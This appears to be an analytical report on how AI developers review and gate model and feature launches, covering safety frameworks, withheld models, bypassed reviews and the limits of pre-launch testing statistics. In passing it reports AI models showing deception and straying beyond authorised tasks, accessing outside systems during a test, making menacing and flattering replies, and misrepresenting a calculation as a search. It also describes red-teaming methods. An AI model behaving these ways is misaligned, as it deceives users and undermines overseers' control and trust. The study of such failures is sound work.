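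Before deployment, OpenAI runs evaluations to see whether the model has reached a new tier of risk. In the weapons category, for example, Tier 2 means that the model can give novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021 could. The company then adds safeguards and judges how much risk is left. It doesn't deploy the model if it considers the remaining risk unacceptable. If it does deploy the model, it records its reasons and the conditions under which they might stop holding. Recording those conditions is a good idea for features too. For example, by the first evening, Google could have used a note that its feature was acceptable only as long as people couldn't mistake the images for real satellite pictures.

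OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for severe risks, describes a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, this group reviews the reports on a model's abilities and safeguards and recommends to OpenAI's leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. On this description, the power to refuse a release lies with the leadership, who also have to think about revenue and competitors. The group can only make a refusal more likely by putting an objection in writing.

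It has become hard for outsiders to tell who does the assessing. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

None of this covers an ordinary new feature in ChatGPT, with one partial exception. OpenAI says it will update its risk report on a model covered by EU law if a new use or integration materially increases the risk, but this still refers to severe risks. The category closest to the Earth button is harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI calls its approach to this category exploratory and has not yet worked out tiers for it. It thinks measures such as monitoring after launch may handle these risks better than testing the model beforehand. Narayanan and Kapoor, who want most defences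 outside the model, would probably agree. But monitoring after launch cannot stop a feature from launching, and in the Earth case journalists did the monitoring.

### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

The published safety frameworks of the other three developers have the same gap. Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, new abilities in a model triggered a review, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards were good enough for deployment. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, according to The Next Web. Anthropic can still hold a model back, and did so later that year, but it now promises less about when it will.

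Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. A leadership team could approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards, and Meta committed not to release a model while it rated the risk as "high". A picture of a stranger on a horse would fall far below that rating. A separate review should have covered the Instagram function, because Meta's 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission requires a privacy review of each new or modified product before launch. Meta has not published that review's findings, so somebody may have objected to including public accounts by default and been overruled.

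xAI relied more on numbers. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 covered malicious use and loss of control, and set test scores as criteria for deployment. A model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on subjects such as biological weapons, and should be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, which puts models under pressure to lie. A fixed score has an advantage over a committee, since nobody can talk it round at the last minute. It also has to be the right score, and "less than half the time" is a surprisingly low bar for honesty. Neither number would have any bearing on a photo button.

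These companies may still review features. Large companies have lawyers, privacy staff and content policies, which a framework for catastrophes wouldn't normally describe. But developers point to these frameworks when people ask how they decide what is safe to release, and a reader could easily think the frameworks cover much more than they do.

### Models held back in 2026

There is good evidence that companies sometimes refuse to release a model. The fullest public record concerns Astra, a line of OpenAI models. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. By 1 September, it had more evidence and decided that Astra met this threshold, the first of its models to do so. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that with the right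 tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

Astra needed stronger safeguards during development as well as at release once it reached the threshold, but it wasn't stopped for good. That August, OpenAI tightened its internal controls after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during a cyber test. The company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The safeguards have to cover development because a release gate can't prevent harm that a model does before release. This matters less for a map button, which can't do much harm until people have it.

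On 28 September OpenAI said it was holding back a further version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* attributes the delay to concerns raised by the company's own researchers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said in Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, and outsiders rarely get clearer evidence of a working gate than a planned release stopped by a failed test.

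The hold was fairly short for the product line, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, says stricter requirements are slowing the company's releases.

Google restricted its Gemini 4 Argon model in the autumn. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This pause is broader than OpenAI's refusal because it applies to unfinished models. Anthropic treated misuse as a sufficient reason to wait, a judgement Google apparently didn't make about the Earth button.

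A request from outside the company can also slow a release. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer, because of security concerns. Anyone using the number of delayed models as evidence about OpenAI's own reviews would need to exclude this one, or at least count it separately.

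All of these decisions were about models. If GPT-6.1 deceives people, it will do so in every product that contains it, so the model is the right place to prevent the deception. The problem with the Earth button was in the product. A company could be strict about problems in its models and careless about problems in its products, and the news from autumn 2026 would look the same.

### Where are the features that reviewers stopped?

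None of the company documents above describes a feature that a review stopped for good. The closest example is a feature that a review changed, such as Cowork with its approval step. This is only limited evidence that reviews rarely block features, because outsiders are much less likely to notice a blocked feature than a withheld model. People expect the next big model, often know its name, and notice when it doesn't arrive. Hardly anyone outside a company knows about a new button before launch day, partly because feature flags keep it hidden. If someone at Google had blocked the Earth button in June, there would have been no news story about it.

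We can probably infer little from companies' silence about whether reviewers refuse features often or rarely. Announcing "We built a tool that could fake war crimes and decided not to release it" would be rather good publicity, but it would also inform competitors about unreleased products, give forgers an idea, and lead people to ask why the company built the tool in the first place, so I would not expect a press office to approve it.

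Publishing a refusal rate would help somewhat, but the rate would be hard to interpret. Suppose Microsoft announced that it had refused 1% of its 2,500 cases, or 25 features. That could mean that reviewers approve nearly everything, or that teams ask for advice early and fix most problems before the final check. Figures for features that a review delayed or changed would help to separate these explanations, especially with a brief note on what the reviewers found.

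Reviews of features that later failed would be even more informative. Google could publish what its reviewers wrote about the Earth button, with names removed, perhaps in its next progress report. But companies choose what goes into these reports, and nothing in Google's last one suggests it would be that candid.

Microsoft's count also doesn't show what share of its AI features were reviewed, because it covers only the cases that entered the process and not the number of features launched in the same twelve months. If the company launched about 2,500 features, coverage was close to complete. If it launched 3,000, some 500 reached users without a case, and a count of reviews would not include them. Most of what is publicly known about skipped reviews comes from people who worked inside these companies.

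## How launches get past a review: insider accounts and interviews

Current and former employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta have described launches that went ahead after a rushed review or over reviewers' objections. Their accounts, together with court testimony and company statements, suggest six ways a launch can get past a review. The company's rules may not cover the launch, or may be looser for anything called a preview. A senior person may overrule the reviewers. The company may set the launch date first and rush the tests to meet it, or it may leave the review to the product team or to software. Finally, reviewers may see a risk and accept it. One launch can involve several of these, and the launch of Google's chatbot Bard may have involved two.

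Most of the known cases concern models and chatbots, which attract more press coverage and lawsuits than a single product feature does. Nobody outside Google knows how, if at all, the Google Earth button got past a review.

### Arguments over whether a rule applies

OpenAI and Microsoft have had a joint board for reviewing releases, the Deployment Safety Board, since 2021. In a statement for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft said the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds. A model above a threshold had to go to the board before its first release or use in a product, along with staff documentation of how they had looked for and reduced risks. OpenAI wrote that the board approved such deployments by either company, and that GPT-4 was the first model to qualify for review.

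Rules like these leave room for argument about whether a small public test counts as a release and whether an upgraded version of an approved model needs a new review.

Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell the company's directors about the test. In winter 2022, he told them that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

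The approval may instead be missing because the rule didn't apply. Microsoft said in 2023 that its chat tests in India had used "earlier models", according to Semafor. If that was true of every test, perhaps none of the models reached the threshold. If Hagey's sources are right, Microsoft let the public use a qualifying model before the board had approved it. Both accounts could be true, since Microsoft may have run more than one test.

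The people using the chatbot would have cared little whether it was being tested or had been released. Fortune (2023) describes a user in India named Gupta, who received a series of menacing replies months before Microsoft launched its new Bing chatbot. One read "You are irrelevant and doomed." When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, the chatbot replied that this was futile.

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, an upgrade from late 2023, came up in May 2026, when a federal court in Oakland heard Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified by video that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. She said "no" when asked whether Altman was telling the truth, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury*. According to AI Directory, Murati had checked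 with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's. She then made sure the model went through the board.

On Murati's account, then, the review took place and the episode was a near miss. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made a stronger accusation the next day, when he questioned an expert on charities on the assumption that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. The expert replied that directors cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. But Piedmont Exedra points out that the expert's role was to give an opinion on the facts as Molo presented them, so the exchange is not evidence that Altman skipped the review.

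SarkariForms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a copy of a Business Insider report, gives a third version. It reports that Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that the supposed exemption was for a launch of GPT-4 Turbo in India. This version probably merges the dispute with Microsoft's earlier test.

Murati's testimony is the best evidence on this point, because she was directly involved and risked a perjury charge if she lied. She now runs a competing AI company, which is a reason for some caution. But she testified that she had wanted Altman to stay on as chief executive in 2023, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), so a simple grudge seems an unlikely motive. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge accepted the jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims. That verdict concerned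 OpenAI's duties to its founding mission and doesn't settle who was right about the safety board.

OpenAI's new directors had already answered Toner and McCauley in 2024 by citing a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which they said had "rejected the idea" that any safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*. Their answer addresses whether the old directors had to fire Altman, but it does not rule out that someone tried to skip a safety review.

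If Murati is right, a spoken assurance from the chief executive was nearly enough to exempt a model from review, and one colleague prevented this by checking. A company could easily fix this weakness by requiring its lawyers to send any exemption to the safety board in writing.

### Previews and experiments

Google released Bard in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT. An anonymous former high-level employee, interviewed in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, said that the experts who reviewed it under Google's AI principles called it unsafe and advised against turning it on. Jen Gennai, who directed the review team, allegedly edited their responses and passed the product up to leadership. Gennai said the decision was sound because Bard was a preview, and demos did not typically go through those review steps. The former employee dismissed this with an obscenity. Google replied that the claims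 were old, reflected one person's view and gave an inaccurate picture of how it launches AI products.

Gennai's defence is sensible for small trials but gets weaker as the audience grows. If a company shows a rough demo to 200 invited people who know it is unfinished, a lighter review is proportionate, and their complaints will improve the final product. But a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to a million people does the same harm whether or not the company calls it a "preview". Setting the level of review by the number of users would keep the benefit of early trials without giving teams a reason to call everything an experiment.

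A preview label doesn't have to mean less testing. Bing's chatbot also began as a preview, but Microsoft says experts put it through many rounds of red-teaming before the preview opened.

In late March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it initially called experimental, without a model card (the public document that sets out a model's limits and safety tests). Nolan and Kahn (2025) point out in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish such reports for major new models. On 2 April a spokesperson told them that Google had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming", but Google still had not published one a week later.

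This is much weaker evidence of a bypass than the Bard allegation, because a document can be late even if the review was thorough, and Google says the review happened. But outsiders could not check that claim while people were already using the model. Google also did not answer when asked whether government testers in Britain or the United States had examined the model. OpenAI had likewise published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after releasing the tool.

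Google has since broken up Gennai's team and moved its work to other departments. It now says it uses expert reviews and launch forums for applications. It is unclear whether an "experimental" label, like the one the Google Earth button had, still lowers the requirements under this system.

### Overruling the reviewers, or not telling them

If Gennai did edit the reviewers' responses, the preview label was only part of how Bard got past review. The reviewers could object, but their objections reached the leadership through a director who could reword them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can also only make recommendations, but it reports directly to the leadership, which makes it harder for anyone in between to soften an objection.

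The former Google employee also described a review system that would have been easy to get around without overruling anyone. Reviewers could ask a product team to test something, but the team could refuse because the two groups had different leaders. Review requests arrived through an online form with no alerts, and a request could sit with someone on leave. There was no deadline unless someone mentioned that the product was about to launch. Many reviewers had no technical background, and department heads could change who did a review. The source said that after the reorganisation, the assessment shifted from how a model might affect users to how it might hurt the business.

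All of this comes from one anonymous person who had left the company and was plainly angry with it. But the details are specific enough for Google to check, and its reply to Fox Business rejected the account in general terms without correcting any of them. The complaint about the form is perhaps the most believable, since it describes ordinary office disorganisation and accuses nobody of bad faith.

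Directors can also lose their say because no one tells them about a launch. Toner said that OpenAI's board learned about the November 2022 launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, according to Fortune (2024). Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified in 2026 that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with it. Neither is a neutral witness, since Toner had voted to remove Altman and Zilis works for a company of Musk's, but their accounts agree that the board was not told beforehand. Toner also said that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes "on multiple occasions", as Silicon UK reported.

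OpenAI has changed its oversight several times since then. In December 2023 it gave its directors the power to reverse executives' safety decisions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). In May 2024 it formed a Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI (2025) says oversees major model releases. Reuters' *OpenAI's safety committee to oversee security practices as an independent body* reports that the company made the committee an independent oversight body later that year.

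Directors can use these powers only if they hear about a problem in time. A newer arrangement might help more with that. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) had begun assessing its models and safeguards from inside the company. The protocols cover discussions with employees and a way to resolve disputes. Assessors who can talk to staff might hear about a skipped review from someone other than the chief executive. But the programme covers models and the systems that monitor them, so it may do little for an ordinary feature.

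### GPT-4o's single week

The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was OpenAI's first big opportunity to use its new procedure for testing models for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. Testers had to fit these evaluations into one week, and OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal. Three people familiar with the events said that some of the safety team felt under pressure to meet a date set by the company's leaders, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

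A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, said that a week had been enough to complete the tests but that the timing was "squeezed" and the team was rethinking its whole approach. Staff had rehearsed for several weeks so they could start as soon as the model was ready, and had people standing by in different cities to run tests, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

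OpenAI writes in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before launch. This is consistent with the insiders' accounts, because the outside testers worked on successive unfinished versions, while the disputed week was for a separate set of tests. A company can truthfully say that it tested a model for months even if it ran one important test in the last few days.

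One week of testing leaves little time to deal with a surprise. If testers discovered on the fifth day that a model gives detailed instructions for growing a pathogen, they would have to find out whether the instructions would work, add a safeguard and run the test again. The launch party was already booked, but OpenAI had a good plan for keeping its date without releasing the new model. In April, the preparedness team and company leaders, including Murati, had agreed that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested.

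The plan still depended on somebody recognising an alarming result, and the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that time to analyse the results would be limited. None of the insiders quoted named a danger that longer tests would have caught. Many employees expected GPT-4o to pass, but they were upset that the company treated its own procedure as an afterthought.

Other people who left OpenAI that year had similar complaints. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the long-term dangers of AI, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates. He had resigned in February, before GPT-4o came out, so his complaint can't have been a reaction to that one launch.

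Held said that OpenAI would allow more time in future. Outsiders can't easily tell how far it has done so, and in 2025 an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users still passed review. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, a month before its planned release, is better evidence that test results can now delay a launch.

### Meta's instant decisions

Meta used to require human approval before a new feature reached users. In 2025 it began to replace much of this with a questionnaire. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported, based on internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team answers questions about its project and usually receives an "instant decision", which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then checks for itself that it has met the requirements.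 Human review is no longer the default, but a person might still review a project if it involves a new kind of risk or if the team asks for more feedback.

A questionnaire might ask the weather app team behind "Tomorrow on your street" whether the button collects personal data and whether it can produce nudity, and the team could honestly answer no to both. If the questionnaire didn't also ask whether users could mistake the pictures for real camera images, the software would flag nothing and the feature would launch.

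Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions", people would still handle novel and complex issues, and it was auditing the automated decisions. But the documents showed that it was considering automation in areas such as AI safety, risks to young people and the spread of falsehoods. These areas are hard to call low-risk as a whole, though many individual decisions within them could be.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, objected more strongly in an interview with the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calling the reporting a mischaracterisation and saying that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He said that people write the rules in advance, software applies them, and anything the software flags or the rules don't address goes to a human. But he confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision.

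Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a decision. If a lawyer writes a rule in January and software uses it to clear a feature in June, Meta can say that a human made the decision, and a critic can say that no human looked at the feature. The accounts also differ on the facts. Sherman gave the example of automated rules for deleting data, followed by a final human review, but the slide that Allyn and Bond saw provided for human review only in some cases and left much of that choice to the product team. Whether human review is guaranteed matters more for a release gate than whether the software uses AI, because someone must be able to refuse the release.

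EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* cites reporting by The Information that Meta's privacy teams could lose their authority to delay launches.

Automation can make reviews more consistent, because software applies the same deletion rule every time, whereas a tired reviewer might forget it. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years on public policy at Facebook, told Allyn and Bond that automated systems could cut duplicated work, and that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, with people checking it. Reviewers who no longer have to check every font change could spend a week on a feature that uses strangers' faces. Whether they do depends on how many reviewers the company keeps and whether unusual cases reach them.

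The documents are better evidence than someone's memory of a meeting, but they mostly describe a plan and don't link the new system to any particular harmful feature. The feature that used photos from public Instagram accounts launched a little over a year later, and Meta hasn't said whether a person reviewed it. Decisions for the European Union were to stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland, so a feature could get different scrutiny there than in the United States.

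### Why a product team might not ask for a harder review

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to prioritize privacy. Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger supported some streamlining but said that self-assessments had sometimes turned into box-checking that missed significant risks. The former employee who described Bard's review said that people at Google who wanted a promotion had to launch new products, and that improving an old one counted for less.

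Interviews with a wider group of workers suggest that these incentives extend beyond one or two companies. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*, interviewed 25 people whose work was to bring AI ethics into product development. Many companies had published principles, but the people responsible for applying them often lacked institutional support. They struggled to get attention for ethical problems in workplaces organised around product launches. Companies also rewarded what they could measure, which puts reviewers at a disadvantage because a company can measure a launch delay but not the hoaxes a review prevents.

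The same interviewees also described frequent reorganisation as a barrier. A reviewer with no formal veto relies on contacts and on engineers' trust, which can take years to build and which a reorganisation can quickly undo. This fits the history of Gennai's team and of OpenAI's safety teams. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the company dissolved her team in 2024 and that she left because she saw no other role there in which she could do the same work. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, but she also said that his own company, xAI, probably took a worse approach to safety than OpenAI, which makes her testimony more credible.

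Ali and colleagues found that people who raised problems often did so at some personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) collected the ethical concerns of 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees in software work across five continents. Even relatively powerful engineers often lacked the power to resolve their concerns, because of insecure personal circumstances and their employers' incentives. These engineers had already spotted the risks, so better training in how to spot them would not have helped much.

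Neither study can show how often a launch gets past a review, because the interviewees were not a random sample and any one of them may have been describing a single bad month. They were also mostly people with concerns to report. A product manager might remember the same meetings differently, perhaps as a reviewer repeatedly raising vague worries just before a deadline. And both studies are from 2023, before companies set up many of their current procedures. Still, the incentives these workers described match the ones that insiders at Google and Meta described to journalists, and it seems unlikely that they all invented the same problem.

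### The risk that Microsoft accepted with Bing

OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 into Bing because inaccurate and bizarre replies would be hard to limit. Microsoft launched the chatbot anyway in February 2023, according to Business Today (2023). Users soon got insulting, untruthful and sulky replies. Microsoft then restricted the chatbot's responses and worked for several months before people could hold long conversations with it again.

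Microsoft describes a careful launch of Bing Chat in its statement for the UK summit. Red-teamers attacked the product, and other testers looked for problems that might arise in innocent use. The company released it in stages, filtered its output and limited the number of exchanges in a session so that conversations would not drift. According to Business Today, Microsoft restricted the responses only after the trouble had started, but the statement gives no date for the session limit, so a reader could easily take it for part of the original design.

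It is debatable whether this was a bypass. Reviewers accept some risk whenever they approve anything, and they may have thought an early lead over Google was worth the risk of a rude chatbot. If they understood how badly it could behave when they approved it, the review worked, even if outsiders would have decided differently. It was a bypass if they greatly underestimated the problem, or if the people who understood it had no say. OpenAI's warning is evidence that somebody raised the risk, but not of how Microsoft's reviewers weighed it.

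Microsoft now sends high-stakes products to its Sensitive Uses programme. It also gives teams guidance on "unsupported uses", which Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* defines as including foreseeable uses that nobody designed or evaluated the system for. An example would be a user arguing with a search engine for two hours.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave a different defence to a New York Times reporter who had just had an unsettling conversation with the chatbot. Scott said that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab", and welcomed the open discussion. Gupta's conversation partly supports this, since it involved a real user outside any lab. But it took place months before the launch, and Semafor reports that early testers had told Microsoft about problems. Microsoft therefore had a chance to learn about the behaviour from a small public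 test before opening the chatbot to a much larger audience.

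## Why tests before launch miss what the public finds

Testers might try a feature a few thousand times, while the public can use it a million times on the first day, so some very rare faults will almost certainly appear only after launch. Kevin Scott's defence of Bing's chatbot, that nobody could have discovered its behaviour in a lab, is most convincing for faults of this kind. A tester could find other faults in five minutes, and a company that mistakes these for rare ones will run more of the same tests when it needs different ones.

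### One failure in 100,000

Suppose the weather app's new button works well, except that one picture in 100,000 shows a drowned person in the floodwater. Each picture then has a 99.999% chance of being clean. If the pictures are independent, the chance that 10,000 test pictures are all clean is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90.5%, so the testers have about a 9.5% chance of seeing the fault. If people make a million pictures on launch day, the company should expect about ten with a body in them, and the chance of none is about 1 in 22,000.

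Testers don't know the true failure rate and have to infer what it could be from a clean result. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers reject any value of p that would make their result less than 5% likely, so the highest value they can't reject satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the highest failure rate they can't reject is about 3/n.

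Under the statistical rule of three, if no test fails, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of tests, at 95% confidence. After 10,000 clean tests, that limit is 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 bad pictures if users made a million on launch day. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean tests. A large company can afford to generate that many pictures, but checking them at ten seconds each would take one person about five months of full-time work. A program could check them much faster, but it would miss some bad pictures.

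Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to published safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, can at best show that a model fails less than about once in 174 tries. Kaur thinks such tests still have some value. A model that failed 1% of the time would pass all 520 only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is good evidence against a common fault. But a model that failed once in 100,000 tries would pass 99.5% of the time, so the same result is very poor evidence against a fault that rare.

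*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that readers learn almost nothing from a company's reported failure rate of "0%" unless it also gives the number of tests. With no failures in 20 tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%, while with none in 20,000 that limit would fall to 0.015%. The reported 0% might also be a small rate rounded down.

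### When 10,000 tests are really 3,000

The rule of three assumes independent tests, and real ones often aren't. A team might write 400 basic prompts and have a program produce 25 versions of each. "Heavy flooding on Mill Road" and "Mill Road badly flooded" will usually succeed or fail together, so the second adds little information. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts to a family and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each, the tests count as about 29% of their nominal number. The team's 10,000 prompts would then count as roughly 2,900, and the limit would rise from 1 in 3,300 to about 1 in 1,000. This correction is only approximate, but leaving it out always makes the company's feature look safer than the tests justify. The prompts are even more clearly dependent when red-teamers adjust each one in light of the last answer, and Kaur would count a hundred such prompts as one trial.

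Models' answers also vary randomly, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single answers from one small language model with the majority of 20 runs, and found that a single try gave the wrong verdict for about 7.5% of prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) repeated 313 harmful requests 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests on a single try, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries.

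Small changes of wording made an even bigger difference. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about 5 in a trillion, but an innocent-looking paraphrase raised it to 1.5 in 1,000. A rate like "one in 100,000" is therefore hard to rely on, because it averages over the ways people happen to phrase requests, and people who want a harmful result don't choose their wording at random. If one of them finds a wording that works and posts it online, a rare failure can become common the same day.

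Angell and colleagues also offer a way to measure rare failures with fewer samples. They alter a model's internal signals to make it less safe, collect harmful answers from this version, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model, like the weather company, couldn't use it.

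### Forecasting from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures that a test is too small to reveal. They estimated each prompt's probability of producing the harmful result, which can be tiny without being zero, instead of only recording whether the prompt failed. Most of the danger in a large launch comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and more users will send worse prompts. The researchers found that the highest probability rises at a fairly regular rate as the number of prompts grows.

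Suppose the worst prompt in a typical batch of 100 succeeds once in 10⁸ tries, and the worst in a batch of 1,000 succeeds once in 10⁶. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6. Under the pattern that Jones and colleagues describe, it falls by another quarter each time the batch grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 prompts should succeed once in 10⁴·⁵ tries (about 32,000), and the worst of 100,000 about once in 2,400. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it.

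They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with another model writing 100,000 requests for each. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. The forecasts underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

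A forecast within a factor of ten is imprecise for a product team, but it may be enough to decide whether a launch needs another month. The method has more serious limits. Jones and colleagues assumed that the public would send the same kinds of prompts as the testers, and that nobody would adapt to the model's answers. Their largest forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many prompts as the test, whereas a popular chatbot handles billions. They also mostly measured the chance of one particular harmful answer, because this took less computation than checking for any harmful answer. The method of Angell and colleagues could replace that shortcut. The researchers also had to name the harm in advance, so a forecast of how often a map button will produce nudity would not show how often it will produce bomb craters.

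Testing with real prompts partly addresses this problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the unreleased model write a new one. The researchers then count the bad replies to forecast how often they will occur after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of bad behaviour. Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate after release, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

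The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model does a sum in its web browser and presents it as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later counted 35.2, 21 times as many. Overall, the method did no better for GPT-5.4 than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the categories a reviewer most needs to know about.

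OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues add that old conversations may not test a new model's new abilities. This is a big problem for a new feature because it has no old conversations. Google presumably had many prompts from other products that used its image model, but people hadn't written them while looking at a satellite view of Gaza.

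### Four prompts and no refusals

None of this arithmetic explains the Google Earth button. Google's filter accepted all four scenes that Henk van Ess asked for. If we treat the scenes as independent trials and the filter refuses such requests at a rate r, the chance of four acceptances is (1 − r)⁴, which is about 5% at r = 0.53. The four acceptances therefore rule out, at the 5% level, a refusal rate above about 53%.

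So the button probably accepted at least 47% of requests like these. At 47%, a tester who tried five of them before launch would have had a 96% chance of getting at least one picture. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses would need 300,000 tests for a similar chance of finding it.

The 53% figure is rough. Van Ess chose the scenes, probably because they would alarm people, and all four prompts came from one person in one sitting. By Kaur's standard, they might count as a single trial. The filter did block some requests, but van Ess's results weren't just luck, since Tech Brew and other reporters got similar pictures the next day.

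This was a failure of scope, meaning that either nobody tested for the harm or the company's rules allowed it (as Meta's allowed pictures of strangers on Instagram). Running more tests of the same kind doesn't reveal such a failure. Suppose the weather company generates 300,000 flood pictures, and a program checks each one for nudity and gore and finds none. The company can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 picture in 100,000 contains nudity or gore that the program would recognise. But all 300,000 might still fool a driver, because the program didn't check for that.

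Kaur shows that a clean result on one set of prompts puts no limit on the failure rate for another set unless there is reason to think the two are alike. Kaur also compared two standard sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real questions from chatbot users. The test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. Most of the users' questions were ordinary, so the comparison doesn't show how well the tests match real attacks.

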